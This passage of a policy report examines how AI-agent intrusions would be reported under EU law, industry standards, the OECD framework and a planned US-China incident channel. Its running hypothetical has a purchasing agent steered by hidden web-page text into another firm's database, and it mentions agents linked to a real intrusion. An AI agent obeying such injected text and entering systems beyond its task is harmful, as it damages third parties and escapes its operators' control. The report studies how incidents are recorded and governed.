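Two efforts that began in 2026 try to reduce the confusion. MOSAIC's *Collective coordination on AI security standardization* describes an agreement among eight initiatives that write AI security guidance, including NIST, the Center for Internet Security and the Coalition for Secure AI, which hosts the technical work on TRACE. At an invitation-only meeting in Washington on 21 April, they agreed to coordinate through the code-sharing site GitHub, remain fully independent and avoid creating more committees. These terms made joining easy, but they don't require anyone to drop a duplicate standard. None of the IETF, ISO, OpenTelemetry or OCSF is a founder, so MOSAIC has little direct influence over most of the logging formats.

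The Linux Foundation (2026) launched the more formal Appia Foundation on 17 June with 13 members, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Siemens. Appia will write criteria for assessing AI systems in separate modules, so that a supplier can pass its evidence to its customers. For example, D could demonstrate once that it logs model calls properly, and A could reuse the result without inspecting D's systems. Appia's executive director, Craig Shank, co-wrote the report by Faveri and colleagues, which Google's charitable arm funded. The report's recommendations and Appia's plans are therefore not independent, though the report may still be right about fragmentation.

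Reusing evidence could save a lot of work. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) merges 154 obligations from three AI governance frameworks into 12 controls for transport systems. In deployments that covered vehicles, roadside equipment and the cloud, this method needed 45.9% fewer documents than handling each framework separately. The figure comes from software run on four model deployments, and practitioners have not tested it. It also measures only how much the rules overlap, so two firms could share all 12 controls and still produce logs that cannot be matched with each other.

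Neither effort does much to reduce the cost to a small firm. A wholesaler like A can't send engineers to a dozen working groups, and it will probably log whatever its agent software produces by default. The makers of that software and the large cloud hosts will therefore have more influence than any committee over which format spreads, much as browser makers did with certificates.

A group of firms can share records before any one format becomes the standard. Firms A and D could use OpenTelemetry's names, B and C could use OCSF, and all four could register hashes of their records under a shared incident number. They would also need a few pages defining words like "blocked", and a test. The most useful test would be a staged break-in in which each firm logs its part and an outsider tries to work out what happened from the records alone.

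## Incident reports to regulators in the European Union and across borders

The exchanges described so far are voluntary, but European law requires companies to report some incidents. In the hypothetical intrusion, firm C, the victim, must do most of the reporting, although it knows the least about the cause. Firm A, whose agent broke in, has the most complete record but may not have to report anything.

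### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its main duties on logs and incidents concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, assess creditworthiness or help to run a power grid. The provider is the company that puts such a system on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Four articles matter for audit data:

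- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot risks and monitor how it behaves in use.
- Article 19 makes the provider keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, sets a different period.
- Article 26 gives the deployer the same duty for the logs under its own control. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.
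- Article 73 makes the provider report a serious incident to the market-surveillance authority in the country where it happened. The limit is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of it, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first.

A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. None of the four articles requires a company to collect another company's logs or match them with its own.

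Most of this has not started. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, gave final approval to changes in the Act in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Under the new dates in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, most high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, start on 2 August 2028. Article 73 is in a part of the Act that has applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it presumably has to wait for the high-risk rules.

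Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. The standards on logging, including the draft ISO/IEC 24970, were still unfinished.

These duties would probably not apply to A's agent even in 2028, because comparing suppliers' prices is not a high-risk use. The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, and nobody intended A's agent to enter C's database.

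#### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Developer D may already have a duty to report serious incidents. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to do so since August 2026.

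A voluntary code of practice defines "undue delay" in days. Developers that sign it agree to send a first report soon after learning that their model was involved in a serious incident. The deadline is 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. They also agree to send updates at least every four weeks, send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keep their documentation for at least five years. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta refused.

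The five-day class matters most for agents, because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention break-ins. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July 2026, so a five-day limit would have expired on 25 July. The limit may not have applied, because the main model was an internal prototype and the Act mostly covers models on the EU market. However, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the attacks. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI sent one.

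Unlike a harmonised European standard, the code does not give developers who follow it a legal presumption that they comply with the Act either. The Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models by October 2026.

### One break-in under several laws

Four other European laws could apply to the intrusion, depending on what C does and what the agent touched. They are the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, the GDPR (data protection), DORA (the digital resilience of financial firms) and the Cyber Resilience Act (products that contain software).

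| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Time limits | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider, to the market-surveillance authority | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | High-risk rules not yet in force |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Developer of a systemic-risk model, to the AI Office | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | In force; the code is voluntary |
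| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, to a national authority or response team | Actual or possible severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month | In force through national laws |
| GDPR | The organisation responsible for the personal data, to the data-protection authority | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | In force |
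| DORA | Financial firm, to its supervisor | Major IT incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, normally within 24 hours of noticing it; an update 72 hours later; a final report a month after that | In force |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer, to a national response team and ENISA | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | In force since September |
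| SAFE | Member company, to SAFE | Unauthorised access, breach or continued probing | Four business days | Draft only |

Suppose C is a bank that noticed the intrusion at 02:40 on Tuesday 1 December and classified it as major at 08:00. Its first DORA report is due by noon the same day. If the agent copied customers' data, C's GDPR report is due by 02:40 on Friday. Its DORA update is due by noon on Friday, and its final DORA report by 4 January. SAFE's confidential report, if SAFE existed, would be due on Monday 7 December. Banks do not have to file a separate NIS2 report, because DORA replaces that duty for them.

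If C makes machinery, it has no DORA duty but probably falls under NIS2. Its early warning would be due at 02:40 on Wednesday and its fuller notification two days later. If C is a small shop, it may have to file only the GDPR report.

The other three firms have much lighter duties:

- B's cloud service ran normally throughout, so it probably has no significant incident of its own to report.
- D must report only if its model has systemic risk, and its time limit starts when it learns that the model was involved. C's logs don't point to D. If A tells D on 15 December, D has until 20 December, by which time C's first report is almost three weeks old and has gone to a different authority.
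- A has to report under NIS2 only if it belongs to a listed sector, which includes food wholesalers but not wholesalers in general. The GDPR is mainly concerned with breaches of data that an organisation already holds responsibility for, which fits C's stolen records poorly.

So the authorities could receive two or three reports from C and none that contains the line of hidden text.

#### Different definitions of the same event

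The forms also require different judgements about the same event. Under DORA's classification rules, an intrusion that affects a critical service is major if the access was successful, malicious and unauthorised and could lead to data loss. The person who hid the text on the web page was malicious and A was only comparing prices, but at noon on Tuesday C doesn't know about either of them, so a cautious bank would assume malice. This problem doesn't arise under SAFE's draft, because intent is not one of its criteria.

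The same harm can also count as more or less serious depending on the form. If the agent copied 40,000 customers' names without interrupting anything, the GDPR is the most obvious law to apply, and whether NIS2 applies depends on how much damage the customers might suffer. If the agent stopped all orders for 30 hours and copied nothing, NIS2 clearly applies, while the GDPR matters only if losing access to personal data put people at risk. The AI Act raises the harder question of whether stolen customer data amounts to a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so under a literal reading, many ordinary data breaches involving high-risk AI would be serious incidents.

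The time limits also start at different moments. Data-protection authorities treat an organisation as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that personal data is affected. The code of practice counts from when the developer discovers that its model was involved. A regulator comparing two reports by date alone could easily conclude that one company was slow to report when it had learned of the incident later.

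### The proposed single entry point

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single website for most of these reports, as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. The EU agency ENISA would run it. A company would file one report, and the site would pass it to each authority entitled to see it. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* calls this "report once, share many". The proposal covers NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the Cyber Resilience Act, and the EU's laws on critical infrastructure and electronic identity. It omits the AI Act, so D would still report separately under that Act.

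The proposal would simplify the delivery of reports more than their contents. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that the proposal leaves NIS2's definition of a significant incident and the required information unchanged. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* describes the existing laws' forms and time limits as similar but not identical. Financial firms have warned that one portal won't necessarily simplify their duties, according to *EU single portal faces battle to unify cyber incident reporting*. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the industry group DIGITALEUROPE asks for one template, consistent time limits and the inclusion of the AI Act, and complains that the present limits make companies send updates too early. Its members would save money from these changes, but C's timetable suggests that the complaint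 is fair.

National governments have objected to the portal. In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden argued in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026) that an EU-level site would add complexity. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that several states later raised concerns about risks to information systems and national security. A store of reports from every bank and power company in Europe would attract spies, as Gold Eagle's store of unfixed flaws might.

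But the EU has already accepted some of that risk. In September 2026, ENISA opened a platform where manufacturers report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). These reports can be more useful to an attacker than C's account of a stolen password. Experience with the platform should show whether a larger one would be safe enough.

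The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position would replace the single site with one entry point in each country and an EU information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). A draft on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publication site, describes the information point as a public website that explains when, where and how to report. The website would help a small firm find the right form but would not send the form to anyone.

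White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council also wants a harmonised framework for notifications and provisions for cross-border incidents. These could be more useful than a portal. If every country's form contained the same incident number and the same definition of "aware", authorities could match reports wherever companies filed them.

None of this is law. The Council and Parliament can start negotiating only when Parliament has its own position, and by 7 December Parliament's talks had paused over a split in its largest political group, according to Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*. Svenskt Näringsliv is a Swedish business federation that supports the simplification.

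### The OECD's common framework

The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 criteria in eight groups:

1. details of the incident, such as its title, date and description
2. the type and severity of the harm
3. the people affected and the principles at stake
4. the industry
5. the data and inputs
6. the model
7. the system's task and output
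8. anything else of use

Most criteria are optional. The mandatory ones cover basic facts, such as what happened, when, and how serious the harm was. This makes a report easy to file, but readers may be unable to tell whether two reports with only these facts involve the same model.

The framework is voluntary, and no government appears to require it. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, published in September 2025, is meant to be consistent with it, which could become the framework's most important use. The framework is designed to let policymakers count and compare incidents across countries. It would not help C match its login with a step in A's trace, because that requires much more specific identifiers.

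### Whether compulsion produces better reports

A legal duty to report can cover firms that would never report voluntarily, but it works much better when honest reporters have some protection. In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and promised not to punish those who reported their own mistakes, although hiding an incident remained an offence. Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, received about 980 reports in the following year, up from 15. Because Denmark changed both rules at once, we can't tell how much of the increase came from the duty and how much from the protection. The reporters were also individuals, and companies may respond differently.

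Mandatory reporting alone leaves many incidents hidden, especially if companies decide for themselves whether an incident is serious enough to report. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) studied US listed companies in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* When an attack that a company had kept quiet came to light, its shares fell by about 3.6% that month, compared with 0.7% for attacks that companies had disclosed themselves. The concealment may have upset investors, but the gap also suggests that companies hid the worse attacks.

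Incident counts from different countries may not be comparable even when the same law applies. By January 2020, 20 months after the GDPR took effect, the law firm DLA Piper had counted 40,647 breach notifications in the Netherlands and 37,636 in Germany, which has almost five times as many people. Both countries used the same legal definition of a breach and the same 72-hour reporting limit. Dutch companies had been reporting breaches under an earlier national law since 2016, so they may have had more practice. A regulator would be wrong to treat the Dutch figures as proof of poor security, or to rank countries by reported AI incidents.

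The shortest time limits probably encourage defensive reports. At noon on the first day, C knows an address, a time and a compromised account. Its lawyers have strong reasons to leave out guesses about the cause, although other victims might most need to know that C suspects another company's agent. An early report is still useful if a response team can use it to warn others, but regulators should require only facts that C already has.

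European law gives some protection to companies that report. Under NIS2, notifying does not in itself increase a company's liability, and organisations can also report near misses voluntarily. German law goes further for data breaches by requiring authorities to get the company's consent before using its notification against it in proceedings for a fine. Like the US safe harbour, these rules protect the report but not the security failure behind it.

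A short compulsory notice and a fuller voluntary exchange could therefore work together. The notice would reveal that an incident had happened, even if the company wanted to hide it. SAFE or a similar body could then ask for traces under stronger confidentiality. For this to help in the invented case, the law would also have to cover operators like A. It could perhaps require anyone who learns that their agent has entered another organisation's systems to tell the victim, which no European incident law clearly does now.

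### The channel between the United States and China

European authorities have at least some power over all four firms if the firms do business in the EU. If A were American and C Chinese, neither government could force the other country's company to hand over a trace, and each government might suspect the other of ordering the intrusion.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for such cases. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House described a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using President Trump's term "super intelligence". China's State Council wrote "AI incidents", although Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to use the new term, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The difference is probably only one of style,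 but an official could read "super intelligence" as covering only the most capable models, which would exclude an ordinary purchasing agent.

The governments also set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, due to meet by November. The channel is at an earlier stage, and Huxiu's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?", 2026) called it a concept. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led for the American side, but China had not clearly named anyone to run its end. The two sides had not settled who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security, or whether one country alone can set the threshold for notification. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, but neither government appears to have published the channel's operators, message format or triggers since.

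Huxiu connects the agreement with a near miss that CNN reported on 18 September. In the spring, an American military analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components bound for Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst rejected the report. The two countries' negotiators met in New York two days after CNN's story, but neither government has linked the events. The case shows a limit of any incident channel, because the Americans did not know they had an incident to report until the senior analyst caught the error. Asking Beijing about the cargo might have helped earlier, if the Americans had been willing to reveal their suspicion.

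Older hotlines have a mixed record. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of accidents that could detonate a nuclear weapon, and they later opened centres, staffed around the clock, to exchange notifications in agreed formats. But in February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. The AI channel would need officials who can reply without waiting for political approval, since an AI agent can spread through a network in the time it takes to arrange a call between ministers.

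The safest messages would tell the other side little that it could not already see or that would stay valuable for long:

| Could exchange | Should probably withhold |
|---|---|
| Time of the incident and the systems affected | How the intruder got in, if the flaw still works |
| Addresses and other signs of the agent's traffic | How the sender detected it |
| Whether the sender ordered the activity | The full trace, with the agent's reasoning |
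| Whether the sender can stop the agent, and how the recipient can block it | The model's weights, training methods and untested abilities |
| A contact who can reply within the hour | The names of other victims |

If A's agent broke into a Chinese hospital, the US government could share everything in the left-hand column without revealing much about D's model. The hospital could block the traffic immediately, and the Chinese government would have a reason to wait before retaliating.

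A government could also abuse the channel by blaming a deliberate attack on a runaway agent. A sender could support its claim that an agent was out of control by attaching a hash of the agent's trace and agreeing to show the trace later to a few inspectors whom both sides accept. The inspectors could check for fabricated entries by comparing the trace with the hospital's own logs, which the sender would not have seen when it sent the hash.
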